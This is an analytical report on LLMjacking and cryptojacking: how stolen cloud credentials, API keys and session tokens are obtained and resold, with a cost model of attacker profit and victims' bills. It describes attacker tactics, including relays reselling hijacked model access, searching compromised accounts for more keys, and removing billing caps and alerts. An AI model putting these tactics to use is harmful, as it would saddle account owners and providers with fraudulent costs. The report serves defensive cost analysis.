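# How stolen compute and model access change the cost of misuse

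## How cloud and model access is billed, and what theft saves an attacker

Cloud computing is the rental of computers, storage and software over the internet. Firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the machines in their own data centres, and customers pay for what they use instead of buying hardware. These firms and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can write, translate, answer questions and produce code. A customer's software sends the provider a secret credential, and the provider measures what the software uses and bills the customer, so anyone else who has the credential can run up charges on the customer's account.

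Criminals have used other people's computers for years to mine cryptocurrency. Since 2024, security companies have also reported theft of access to language models, with bills reaching $1 million in the worst cases. The size of these bills doesn't measure how much theft lowers the cost of crime, because the attacker still has to obtain a working credential and get something of value from the access before the owner notices.

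### What providers charge for

Most cloud services charge by the amount used. A rented machine is billed by time, at a rate that depends on its size and chips. A language model is usually billed by the token, a piece of text that in English averages somewhat less than a word. Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and the provider charges for both input and output tokens, usually at a higher price for output.

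Sysdig, a cloud security software company, gave the 2024 price of Anthropic's Claude 2 as $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens. These prices are long out of date, but they illustrate how charges add up. One of Sysdig's sample log entries records a request for a story, with 16 input tokens and 300 output tokens. At those prices, the request would cost about three-quarters of a cent. To spend $500 an hour, a customer would have to make about 68,000 such requests.

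Software can do that easily. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* on a theft in which the attackers made more than 500,000 calls to a language model in under eight hours, or over 62,000 an hour. At the price of the wizard story, 500,000 calls would cost only about $3,700. Calls that carry long documents or use more expensive models can cost many times more, so the bill is hard to estimate from the number of calls alone.

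Providers bill many accounts after use, so the payment process doesn't stop a sudden surge in spending. A quota can slow the surge by restricting the rate of use, for example to a set number of tokens per minute. To stop it, an account needs a spending cap, which limits how much it can spend in a day or month. A prepaid balance also works as a cap, unless it refills automatically.

Credentials differ in how much access they give. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid service, with the use billed to the key's owner. The program sends the key with each request, and the provider checks the key but doesn't see who is using it. A key for a language model typically gives access to one provider's models and little else, so most of the damage from a stolen key is charges to its owner.

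A cloud credential is any secret that gives control of a cloud account, such as an access key or a service account key (a key for an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person). Depending on its permissions, it may let the holder start new machines, read stored data, create further keys or switch on services that the owner has never used. In several of the incidents that Sugue describes, the victim had not activated any language model service before the attackers did. An organisation can therefore be billed for AI services even if it had not planned to spend anything on them.

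A session token is a secret that a browser keeps after login so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. It is unrelated to the tokens of text that providers count. Anyone who copies a session token can use the account as if they had logged in. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a group that tricked users of a language model service into handing over their session tokens. This let the group bypass passwords and multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that many services require. If the stolen session belongs to a flat-rate subscription, extra use may add nothing to the owner's bill. Instead, the provider bears the cost or the owner's allowance is used up, and the stolen use has to be valued at its list price.

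### Cryptojacking and LLMjacking

In cryptojacking, an attacker uses someone else's computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means running calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins, which the attacker keeps. *SoK* (2021), an academic survey of cryptojacking malware, notes that the victim's machine uses more electricity and runs more slowly.

LLMjacking is the unauthorized use of someone else's paid access to large language models. Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, after its researchers saw attackers steal cloud credentials from a vulnerable server and use them to try to access Claude models. The attackers' script could test credentials against ten AI services. Sysdig also found signs of a relay, a service that forwards customers' prompts to a model through accounts or keys that the operator controls, and inferred that the attackers meant to sell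 access. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), also written for Sysdig, extends the term to model servers that their owners have left open on the internet, where no credential is needed.

In both cryptojacking and LLMjacking, the victim pays for computing that the attacker uses. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, classifies them separately. Its *Resource Hijacking* (2024) lists mining under the hijacking of computing power and LLMjacking under the hijacking of cloud services, along with the abuse of a victim's email and text-message accounts to send spam. This division makes economic sense because a mined coin has a market price whoever holds it, while a language model's answer is worth money only to someone who wanted it. So an LLMjacker, unlike a cryptojacker, needs either customers or a use of their own.

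LLMjacking can also run up large charges faster than cryptojacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November by its threat intelligence group and its incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that cryptojacking consumes resources gradually, while LLMjacking can produce large charges within hours. According to their figures, as relayed by The Hacker News, some incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and totals reached up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. These figures come from cases that Mandiant responded to. Companies don't generally call in outside investigators for small overcharges, so the figures show how bad a theft can get, but not what a typical one costs. Mandiant also has a commercial interest in the threat, because it sells incident response.

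Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on. Morin calls it "the new cryptomining". Both may be right, but how quickly victims' bills grow is weak evidence for either claim. Criminals will prefer whichever crime is more profitable, and a crime that runs up a large bill for the victim can still earn the criminal little.

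### A cost model for one stolen credential

A simple model keeps the bill and the income apart. It starts with the billed value B, which is what the provider charges, at list price, for the use of one stolen credential:

B = min(s × T, C)

Here s is the spending rate in dollars an hour, T is the credential lifetime (the time from first misuse until the credential stops working) and C is the cap, the most that the account can spend. The attacker spends at rate s until the credential stops working or spending reaches C. Quotas limit s, detection and revocation shorten T, and spending caps set C. Sysdig's estimate that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day covers only s, which Sysdig calculated from a quota and a price.

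The attacker's net gain is then

v × B − a − o

where v is the realised fraction, the share of the billed value that the attacker actually gains, whether as income or as spending avoided. The term a is the cost of one working credential, and o is the cost of operating it, which includes testing the credential, running a relay, collecting payments and dealing with customers.

For an attacker who buys credentials, *a* is the listing price divided by the share of listed credentials that work. If one in five works, a buyer has to pay for five on average to get a live one. Results vary widely, and even if each purchase is an independent draw, about a third of buyers will get no live credential from their first five. An attacker who steals credentials directly pays no listing price, so *a* is the cost of the theft divided by the number of live credentials it yields.

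In an invented example, a credential costs $10 on a criminal market and one in five works, so a working credential costs an average of $50 (a = $50). Operating costs add another $50. With no spending cap in place, the attacker runs up $500 an hour in charges for eight hours, for a billed value of $4,000. An attacker who resells the access for a tenth of that value (v = 0.1) takes in $400 and nets $300 after costs. The victim's bill is more than thirteen times the attacker's profit.

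The reseller breaks even when v × B equals a + o, which happens at a billed value of $1,000, or after two hours at $500 an hour. An attacker who wants the inference for their own work, and would otherwise have paid list price for all of it, saves the full amount billed to the victim. For this attacker v = 1, so the break-even point is $100, which they reach after 12 minutes at the same rate.

| Invented example | Reseller (v = 0.1) | Own use, would have paid list price (v = 1) |
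|---|---|---|
| Net gain after eight hours, no cap | $300 | $3,900 |
| Billed value needed to break even | $1,000 | $100 |
| Time needed to break even | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Net result with a $200 cap | loss of $80 | gain of $100 |

A $200 cap stops both attackers after 24 minutes. The reseller has taken in $20 against costs of $100, a loss of $80. The other attacker's gain falls by 97% but is still $100. To eliminate that gain, the provider would have to set the cap below $100 or revoke the key within 12 minutes. A cap that low would also block the many honest customers who need to spend more than $100.

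MITRE ATT&CK reasonably says that preventive controls cannot easily stop this kind of hijacking, because the attacker uses service features that work as designed. Although a cap doesn't prevent key theft, it can make a stolen key not worth buying.

Controls also have a combined effect that is easy to miss when each is considered separately. If providers and code-hosting sites find and cancel leaked keys faster, so that only one listed credential in twenty works, a rises from $50 to $200 at the same $10 price. The reseller now needs five hours to break even. The attacker with v = 1 needs only half an hour, but under the $200 cap that attacker now loses $50 on each credential, a loss that neither measure would have caused alone.

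The saving from theft is easy to calculate once the inputs are known, but the inputs are hard to establish. Listing prices for stolen access are especially misleading. Herley and Florêncio explain why in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, which examines the chat-room markets for stolen card numbers in the 2000s. Sellers there asked between 50 cents and $12 for a card that might have had thousands of dollars available. They argue that prices were this low because buyers could not tell a good card from a worthless one, and many sellers, known as rippers, simply took the money. Buyers therefore marked down every offer, which left sellers with good cards little reason to use the open market, and the average quality fell further.

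A low asking price may therefore mean that most of the stock is dead, which is why the price must be divided by the share that works to find what a working credential costs. Herley and Florêncio also point out that a seller can sell the same credential several times. If four resellers in the example buy the same key and split its $4,000 of use evenly, each gets $1,000 of billed value and exactly breaks even. In practice, their combined traffic might also get the key noticed sooner. Buyers who deal repeatedly with a seller they trust avoid many of these problems, so a is probably lower for organised groups than the public listings imply.

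### Why the realised fraction is usually below one

The argument depends mostly on v, which is also the hardest term to observe. For a reseller, it depends on how far the resale price is below list price and how much inference customers use for what they pay. Sugue mentions a relay that pushed almost $1 million of model costs onto one victim while offering unlimited access for about $60 a month. If a customer pays $60 and uses $1,000 worth of inference at list price, the operator's realised fraction is 0.06. To collect the full $1 million at $60 a month, the operator would have had to sell nearly 17,000 months of access.

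When attackers use the stolen access themselves, v = 1 only if they would have bought the same amount from the same provider at full price. Someone who would have made do with a free model or a $20 subscription saves only what that alternative would have cost. Sysdig observed that high prices normally push developers to be economical and that attackers have no such incentive. People who do not pay per token will keep using tokens long after the next one is worth less than its price, and the bill counts all of those tokens in full.

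The best early evidence on how people used stolen access supports a low estimate of what many of them saved. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) analysed prompts that attackers sent through compromised Amazon accounts and classed about 95% of them as role-play, in which the model acts as a character. It is unlikely that most of these users would have paid the list price. However, Sysdig could read only the prompts of attackers who had not checked whether the account kept logs, and more careful criminals may well have more valuable uses.

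For some users, however, v can rise above one. Sysdig found that some of the demand came from people whom a provider had banned and from people in countries under sanctions. Neither group can simply buy access at list price. If their next-best option is a foreign intermediary who charges a premium, theft saves them more than the list price. Theft also gives them access, so a comparison of prices alone will understate what the credential is worth to them.

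### When computing is a small part of the budget

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sugue that securing these accounts would protect the wider community from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". Stolen access can cause such a deluge only if computing makes up a large enough share of an attack's cost.

If computing makes up 5% of the cost of an attack, free computing cuts the total by at most 5%. Suppose a fraud costs $10,000 to carry out, of which $500 goes on language models and the rest on labour, stolen contact lists and people who launder the money. With a stolen credential from the earlier example, which costs $100 to obtain and run, the attacker saves $400, or 4%. If each account is capped at $200, the attacker needs three credentials, which cost $300, and saves $200, or 2%. A fraud that brings in $15,000 would be profitable without the theft,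 so stolen access changes the decision only for frauds that would otherwise lose a little money.

This limit assumes that the attacker keeps working in the same way, which may not hold. Suppose that AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) could do most of the labour in the same fraud for $11,000, of which $6,000 is inference at list price. An attacker who pays for computing would choose the older method, because it is $1,000 cheaper. An attacker who uses stolen credentials would need two, each good for $4,000 of use and together costing $200, so the agent version would cost $5,200. That is 48% less than the older method, although computing was only 5% of the older method's budget.

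The relevant share is therefore the one in the method the attacker ends up using. The saving still cannot exceed that share, which here is $6,000 out of $11,000, or about 55%. We can't tell from the size of the victims' bills whether any real attack looks like the second example. That would take evidence on how much inference criminals use and what work it replaces.

Free computing might lead an attacker to attempt many more frauds, even if each is only slightly cheaper than before. But each attempt still needs its other inputs, and if those make up 95% of the cost, they still limit how many frauds the attacker can attempt.

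### What the victim's bill leaves out

The bill is usually far higher than the attacker's gain. It is also a poor measure of society's loss, which can be larger or smaller than the bill.

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, uses theft to show how transfers of wealth can leave society worse off. The transfer itself destroys nothing, but the chance to make one draws effort into stealing and into guarding against theft, and society loses the useful things that effort could have produced. Posner adds in a footnote that stolen goods may be worth less to the thief than to the owner, which is a further loss.

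Stolen inference fits this account only in part. A stolen radio already exists, whereas stolen inference uses electricity and chip time that nobody would otherwise have spent on it, or displaces a paying customer. In the invented example, the power and hardware behind the $4,000 bill might cost the provider $1,500, with the rest going to overheads and profit. If the relay's customers, who paid $400, valued what they got at $600, the waste on the inference itself is $900, far less than the bill. But if the victim's engineers also spend a week tracing the intrusion and replacing keys, at a cost of $5,000, the total loss is $5,900, well above the bill. If the provider waives the charge, the victim's bill drops to zero, but the attacker's gain and the loss to society do not change.

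Some of the harm does not appear on the victim's bill. Sysdig notes that an attacker who uses up the quota can lock the victim out of its own models. Any crime the attacker commits with the stolen access also has its own victims, who may have no connection to the account's owner.

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, requested by the UK Ministry of Defence, distinguishes criminals' revenue from victims' direct losses, indirect losses to everyone else and the cost of defence. The cost to society is the sum of the last three. The study finds that revenue is in practice well below direct losses. In 2010, one botnet, a network of hijacked PCs, sent a third of the world's spam and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. The study also notes that botnets are cheap for criminals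 because the PCs' owners pay for the machines. LLMjacking also leaves victims to pay for what criminals use, but model access is far more expensive.

Definitions of direct loss differ on whether they cover a fraudulent cloud bill. Anderson and colleagues count any loss that the victim feels, which would include the bill. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, count only money that leaves the victim's account and reaches a criminal's. The money for a hijacked account goes to Amazon or Google, so it falls outside that definition, and it does not fit neatly under their headings for response or defence either. Their estimate for all cybercrime is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a million-dollar cloud bill would make no visible difference to the total.

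Lukosiute and colleagues also warn that security vendors may inflate damage figures, since large ones bring publicity. Herley and Florêncio argued that defenders who exaggerate the rewards of crime attract new attackers, who enter at the bottom of the market and earn very little but still leave their victims with the costs. Nobody has measured whether this is happening with LLMjacking, but readers can easily mistake a headline about a $1 million bill for a report that attackers earned $1 million.

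## What stolen compute earns from cryptocurrency mining

Mining is the one use of stolen computing whose income outsiders can measure with some confidence. The services that pay miners often publish their payments, and the coins have a market price. Researchers have used these records to estimate what thousands of criminal operations earned. Estimates of the realised fraction are much rarer, because they also require a price for the computing. The estimates are about 2% for two cloud cases from 2021 and 2022, and a little under 30% for a fraud prosecution.

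### From a hijacked machine to a coin

A cryptocurrency records its transactions on a shared ledger called the blockchain. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions by solving a puzzle that requires trial and error, and the network pays the winner in new coins. A machine's chance of winning depends on how many guesses it makes per second compared with all the other miners, so an ordinary computer working alone might earn nothing for years.

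Miners get round this by joining pools. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (Konoth, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2019) explains that a pool gives each machine puzzles that suit its speed, and the machine sends back solutions, called shares, as proof of its work. When any member wins a block, the pool divides the reward according to the number and difficulty of the shares each machine sent. Even a weak machine then earns a small, fairly steady income.

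An attacker can join a mining pool like anyone else. They take over machines, or start new ones with a stolen cloud credential, and install a mining program that submits work to the pool under the attacker's wallet address, which works like an account number. The pool pays that wallet for the work of all the machines, and the attacker sells the coins on an exchange.

Bitcoin is no longer worth mining with stolen compute, because ordinary computers can't compete with chips built solely for Bitcoin's calculation. Most cryptojackers have instead mined Monero, a cryptocurrency launched in 2014. Its original mining puzzle needed frequent access to memory as well as fast calculation, and *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, 2019) notes that the memory caches inside consumer processors suit such a puzzle well. Monero's developers also changed the algorithm periodically.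 *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) explains that this discouraged people from building specialised chips, since a chip for one algorithm is of little use for the next. In late 2019 Monero switched to RandomX, another algorithm meant for general-purpose processors.

The same features suit cloud machines. Sysdig (2022) points out that most of them have no graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once and could mine other coins more profitably. Monero also hides who paid whom, which makes the proceeds hard to trace. Researchers can't follow the money on the blockchain, so they have to rely on what the pools publish.

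### What mining malware has earned

The first large measurement of this income dates from when Bitcoin was still worth mining on a hijacked PC. In *Botcoin*, Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2014) collected about 2,000 malicious programs and extracted the wallet addresses. They added leaked data and interviews with pool operators, then looked up the pools' payments in Bitcoin's public ledger. They estimated that ten botnets earned about 4,000 bitcoins over two years. Patringenaru's *Using Stolen Computer Processing Cycles to Mine Bitcoin* (2014), a university announcement of the study, gives a total of at least 4,500. One of the botnets, BMControl, earned about 3,000 bitcoins in a single year.

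Huang and colleagues show BMControl's takings falling from $300 a day to $30. The potential income from a single ordinary processor fell proportionally more, from 20 cents a day to a fifth of a cent, because much faster machines were now mining the same coins. Some botnet operators switched to Litecoin, which used a different puzzle.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil did the same on a much larger scale, starting with 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019. About 1.2 million of these were mining programs or their supporting files. They inspected the programs' code and ran some of them in isolation to find the wallet each one mined for. They then grouped programs that shared wallets, servers or other infrastructure into campaigns and added up what the pools had paid to each campaign's wallets.

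Researchers found 2,235 malware campaigns that mined Monero and had earned about 741,000 coins, or 4.37% of all Monero in circulation. They valued the coins at about $58 million, using the exchange rate on the day of each payment where they knew it and an average rate of $54 per coin elsewhere. The true total is probably higher, because one popular mining pool doesn't publish its payments and the malware contained nearly 5,000 email addresses used as accounts there.

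Income was very unevenly spread. Ten campaigns earned more than the other 2,225 combined, and the largest earned about 22% of all the coins, worth about $20 million. But 2,013 campaigns, or 90%, each earned fewer than 100 coins over their whole lives. (The paper's text gives 99%, but its breakdown by earnings shows 90%.) At the sample's average value of about $78 a coin, 100 coins were worth $7,800. A campaign may also include several criminals who rented the same infrastructure, and each of them would have earned less.

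Timing explains some of this spread. About half of the 15 campaigns that earned more than 10,000 coins had run for around four years, while 70% of the smallest lasted less than a year. The early starters mined when coins were easier to get but worth less. One campaign's 20,694 coins were worth $38,000 on the days the pools paid them out. A campaign that started nearly two years later earned 22,520 coins worth $5 million.

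Income estimates depend heavily on the date of the exchange rate. Konoth and colleagues cite a piece of malware that had earned 58,577 Monero. Those coins were worth about $88,000 at the price when the attack began ($1.50 a coin) and $8.2 million at the price on 1 September 2017 ($140 a coin). An attacker who kept all the coins would have had $8.2 million by then, but so would anyone who bought $88,000 of Monero when the attack began and held it. Most of the $8.2 million is a return on speculation, and counting it as income from stolen computing would greatly overstate what the computing was worth.

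Each hijacked machine earns little. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the largest campaign's wallets to the pools in September 2018, and the pools banned two of them. One pool operator told them that machines at 5,352 internet addresses had mined for one wallet and machines at 8,099 addresses for the other. The wallets had received about 363 and 1,284 coins, or roughly $5 and $12 per address at $78 a coin. Addresses don't correspond exactly to machines, so these figures give only the order of magnitude of earnings per machine.

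The hard part for these operators was getting and keeping control of thousands of machines. Mining software was cheap. On criminal forums in the same study, a customised miner cost $13, and one disguised against antivirus software cost $35 on average. But operators had to update it on every machine each time Monero changed its algorithm. About 72% of the campaigns had stopped by around the time of the April 2018 change, and more than 96% by the March 2019 change. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest that the changes acted as an accidental countermeasure. They may be right, although most of these campaigns were short-lived and some would have ended anyway.

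Criminals also mined in web browsers by adding a script to a website so that visitors' computers mined while the page was open. Bijmans and colleagues crawled 48.9 million domains in early 2019, about a fifth of the internet, and found 5,190 that were mining without consent, or roughly one in 9,000. In a separate crawl, they identified 204 campaigns, the largest covering 987 sites.

The number of websites running a mining script is a poor guide to income. In the second half of 2018, the mining service CoinImp handled far more traffic than Coinhive, although Coinhive's script was on many more sites. Bijmans and colleagues quote an earlier estimate of $2,012.90 a month for one campaign, based on the five sites then known. They found 28 sites in that campaign and thought it probably made a lot more, but even six times as much would be only about $12,000 a month.

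Coinhive kept 30% of what its users mined. It shut down its mining service in March 2019, blaming the lower price of Monero and a fall in mining activity. The number of mining sites then collapsed. Most affected sites did not switch to a competitor, as one would expect if hackers had planted many of the scripts and then lost interest or access.

### Income against the cloud bill

None of these studies gives a realised fraction at cloud prices, because the owner of an infected PC receives no bill for the computing. A comparison with list prices requires mining on rented machines.

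The best-known figure comes from Sysdig, which studied TeamTNT, a cryptojacker that may be a single person. TeamTNT had been attacking badly secured cloud servers since late 2019. Sysdig estimated that it had mined about $8,100 of Monero and cost its victims about $430,000, or $53 for every dollar it earned.

Sysdig's researchers arrived at the $8,100 by analysing malware that they could attribute to TeamTNT, some from the company's own decoy machines and some from public malware collections. The programs contained wallet addresses, which sometimes led to further programs and wallets. The researchers excluded wallets that seemed to belong to imitators. They say they recovered ten TeamTNT wallets, of which their table lists nine, with total earnings of 39 coins. At the April 2022 price of about $208 per coin, these were worth $8,120.

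Sysdig estimated the $430,000 from its own tests, not by adding up victims' bills. It ran mining software on various kinds of rented Amazon machines, found a median cost of about $11,000 per coin, and multiplied that by the 39 coins to get $429,000. Faster machines finished sooner, but Lang (2022) notes in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, Sysdig's article about the research, that their hourly price rose roughly in line with their processing power, so they were not much cheaper per coin.

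The number of coins is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out:

v = coin price ÷ cost of computing per coin = $208 ÷ $11,000 ≈ 1.9%

Miscounting TeamTNT's wallets would therefore change the totals but not the ratio. If Sysdig had found only a tenth of them, the true income would be $81,200 and the modelled bill $4.29 million, which is still 53 to 1. The ratio does depend on the estimated cost of $11,000 per coin. If the real cost were half that, the ratio would be about 26 to 1 and the realised fraction 3.8%.

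Sysdig may have missed many wallets. It reports that TeamTNT allegedly compromised more than 10,000 machines in one campaign. If all of them mined for the nine wallets, they earned an average of 81 cents each. Either most of the machines mined very briefly or much of the money went to other wallets. Sysdig believes the true impact was probably much higher.

The modelled bill may also be far from what victims paid. TeamTNT mostly broke into servers that were already running. Many owners would have paid the same hourly price without the mining, so the attack would have slowed their servers but added little to their bills. Sysdig's figure is best read as the billed value of the computing TeamTNT used.

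Tom's Hardware's *$45,000 AWS Crypto-Mining Hack Generates $800 of Monero* describes a December 2021 case in which an Amazon Web Services customer found $45,000 in charges after someone used the account for mining, which the customer said had gone on for a few weeks. The attacker mined six Monero, worth about $800, or 1.8% of the charges.

The $45,000 bill in this case is reliable, but the count of six coins is less certain because the article does not explain where it came from. The close agreement with Sysdig is also partly luck. The bill works out at $7,500 of computing per coin, about a third less than Sysdig's figure, but the article values a coin at only $133. At Sysdig's $208, the six coins would have been worth about $1,250, or 2.8% of the bill. "About 2%" is a fair but rough summary of the two cases.

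### Why Charles Parks did better

Charles O. Parks III, a self-styled cryptocurrency influencer, got a much better return. Between January and August 2021, he defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million in computing and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025). He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

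Parks opened accounts under various names and companies and didn't pay, a form of sign-up fraud that needed no one else's credentials. He told one provider that he was building an online training business for 10,000 students. According to the announcement of his indictment, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), he also persuaded the providers to raise his service levels and defer billing, and deflected their questions about the growing debt. In the cost model, this raised the cap C and lengthened the lifetime T.

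| Case | Computing at the provider's price | Coin mined | Computing per $1 of coin | Realised fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeamTNT, at April 2022 prices | $429,000 (modelled) | $8,120 | $53 | 1.9% |
| Hijacked Amazon account, December 2021 | $45,000 (billed) | about $800 | $56 | 1.8% |
| Parks, January to August 2021 | over $3.5 million (unpaid) | nearly $1 million | about $3.50 | about 28% |

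The type of machine probably explains part of why Parks got so much more coin for each dollar of computing. Longer access and a higher cap explain his large totals, but not this difference. Parks mined Ether and Litecoin as well as Monero, and miners at that time used GPUs for Ether. If his higher service levels let him rent GPUs, he could have earned much more per dollar than someone who mined Monero on ordinary processors. The prosecutors did not publish a breakdown by coin or machine, so this can't be checked.

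The ratio also depends on coin prices. The prosecutors do not say whether they valued Parks's coins when he mined them, when he sold them or at some other time. In a year when prices moved a great deal, that choice could change the ratio substantially. The earlier Monero figures show how much such a choice can change an estimate.

The price of the computing is also uncertain. The announcement does not say whether the $3.5 million is based on list prices, discounted prices for large customers or the providers' own costs. A large discount would improve the ratio even though Parks mined no more coin. If hardware and power made up 37.5% of the price, as in the invented example of social cost earlier, the computing would have cost the providers about $1.3 million, which is still more than he mined, though not by much. On the same assumption, TeamTNT's computing would have cost about $161,000 to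 supply, or 20 times what the group earned.

The scheme seems to have taken Parks little work. He boasted in a video that he had spent ten days writing a mining script and had then not worked for the rest of the year. After he was caught, he had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes, with restitution still to be set. Nobody could repeat the whole scheme today, because Ethereum, the network behind Ether, stopped rewarding miners in September 2022.

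### Why mining loses money at cloud prices

At Sysdig's estimated cost, a paying customer would spend $11,000 to mine one Monero coin worth $208, losing about 98% of the money. Even with a 90% discount, the customer would spend $1,100 per coin and lose more than 80%.

We should expect this from how mining works. A network such as Monero's issues new coins on a schedule and makes the puzzle miners must solve harder when more computing power arrives. If mining becomes unusually profitable, more people join and everyone's share of the coins falls, until mining barely pays for the last people to join, who are likely to have cheap electricity and their own hardware. A cloud customer competes with these miners while also paying for the provider's buildings, staff, spare capacity and profit. Many businesses value being able to rent a machine for a single hour, but that doesn't help anyone mine coins.

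Cloud miners' earnings therefore rise by less than the coin price does. If the price of Monero doubled and nothing else changed, Sysdig's realised fraction would rise from 1.9% to 3.8%. But the higher price would attract more miners, each machine would then earn fewer coins, and the fraction would fall back. The 2% figure is for 2021 and 2022, and today's could be higher or lower, but the fraction would have to rise more than fiftyfold for mining to break even at Sysdig's cost per coin.

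Cryptojackers reduce what honest miners earn. Someone who doesn't pay for computing will keep mining even when it yields very little, and the added computing power makes the mining puzzle harder for everyone else. Since the network issues about the same number of coins either way, the coins that go to a thief would otherwise have gone to other miners. TeamTNT's $8,120 was in effect a transfer from those miners, and the computing behind it produced almost nothing of value to anybody else.

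Theft makes mining profitable because the thief doesn't pay for the computing. The thief keeps the 2 cents that each dollar of computing yields and pays only to obtain and operate the access. Without theft, there would have been no mining on the machines TeamTNT used, because nobody would have paid $430,000 to mine $8,120 of Monero. The $430,000 is therefore not an amount that TeamTNT saved.

Because the realised fraction is so low, a miner needs a lot of computing to cover even small costs. In the earlier invented example, an attacker spent $100 to buy and operate a working credential and ran up $500 an hour in charges. At v = 0.02, a miner would need $5,000 of billed value to break even, which would take ten hours, compared with two for the reseller of model access. If the credential stopped working after eight hours, the miner would have earned $80, leaving a $20 loss after costs. With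 a $200 spending cap, the miner would earn only $4 before costs.

Miners who buy credentials one at a time would therefore struggle to make money unless each account could run up a bill in the thousands of dollars. The $45,000 Amazon case shows that some accounts can. Miners can instead keep the cost of access very low, as TeamTNT did by building automated tools to find and take over exposed servers in bulk. If it did earn only 81 cents per machine, spending even a dollar to break into each one would have lost it money.

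## How keys and session tokens are stolen, and how many still work

People who resell model access or use it themselves can afford to pay more for a credential than miners can, but their profit also depends on how many credentials they have to try before finding one that works. Leaked and stolen credentials are plentiful and often free, but most of those researchers have tested did not work. At sellers' asking prices, a buyer probably pays between $15 and $170 for each working credential.

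### Sources of supply

Many keys leak because programmers write them into code and then publish it. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, keeps a project's earlier versions, so anyone can recover a key even after the programmer deletes it. Keys also leak through websites when the tools that prepare a site for publication copy a key into a script that every visitor's browser downloads. A newer source of leaks is the "skill", an add-on that equips an AI agent for a particular task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 520 skills that leak credentials. Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities, because agent software passes whatever a skill prints, including any key, to the language model.

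An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer. Criminals bundle the data from each computer into a "log" and sell logs individually or by subscription.

Attackers also plant malware in the free software packages that developers build into their own programs. The malware steals credentials from each developer who installs the package and can spread through whatever that developer publishes next. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses the data stolen from 6,943 machines in one such attack, Shai-Hulud 2. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked, or more than one for every two machines. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, thinks thefts like this could supply relays for years. But the largest group of live secrets, about 28%, was GitHub credentials,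 which mainly give access to code, not to language models. They are still useful to a relay because private code may contain other keys.

A compromised cloud account can be worth much more than a single key because it can lead to many other credentials, which spreads the cost of the theft. In the LLMjacking cases that Google described in November 2026, attackers most often got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential or session token, according to The Hacker News. They then searched the victim's code, databases and stores of secrets for more credentials. They had a good chance of finding some, since GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of the private code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

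Unit 42 reports that attackers with a privileged developer account can create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. In the cost model, this raises the spending cap C and probably lengthens the lifetime T.

Some attackers don't need a credential, because owners leave model servers open to the internet. Sysdig describes a group that scanned for such servers, checked what each could do and sold the access. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists open servers, leaked keys and free public services among five ways to get inference without paying. An attacker only has to find an open server to use it, but it usually runs a model that anyone can download, so access to it should sell for less than access to the leading commercial models.

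### What Okta found in 5,871 infostealer logs

On 2 August 2026, criminals released 7 gigabytes of infostealer logs for free on the messaging service Telegram. The logs came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Researchers at Okta, which sells login and identity software, searched them for session tokens and API keys for AI services, and counted the tokens that had not expired by the day of the release.

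| Provider | Different session tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 | 30% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 | 6.9% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 | 4.2% |
| Gamma (AI presentations) | 160 | 131 | 154 | 2.6% |
| Cursor (AI coding) | 32 | 16 | 26 | 0.4% |

Okta's conclusion that most infected machines held AI-related session tokens is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for all their services, so most of these tokens probably belong to people who were reading email or shopping. A Google login also opens Gemini, Google's AI model, but the count doesn't show how many of these people used it or paid for it.

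OpenAI is missing from this table because its tokens are in a different format, which Okta counted separately. Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, mostly from OpenAI, but doesn't say how many machines they came from. Anthropic's tokens averaged about 1.4 per machine. At that rate, the 2,937 tokens would have come from about 2,100 machines, or 36% of the total. The share of machines with exposed AI accounts is therefore substantial, but probably well below the 71% that the Google figure suggests.

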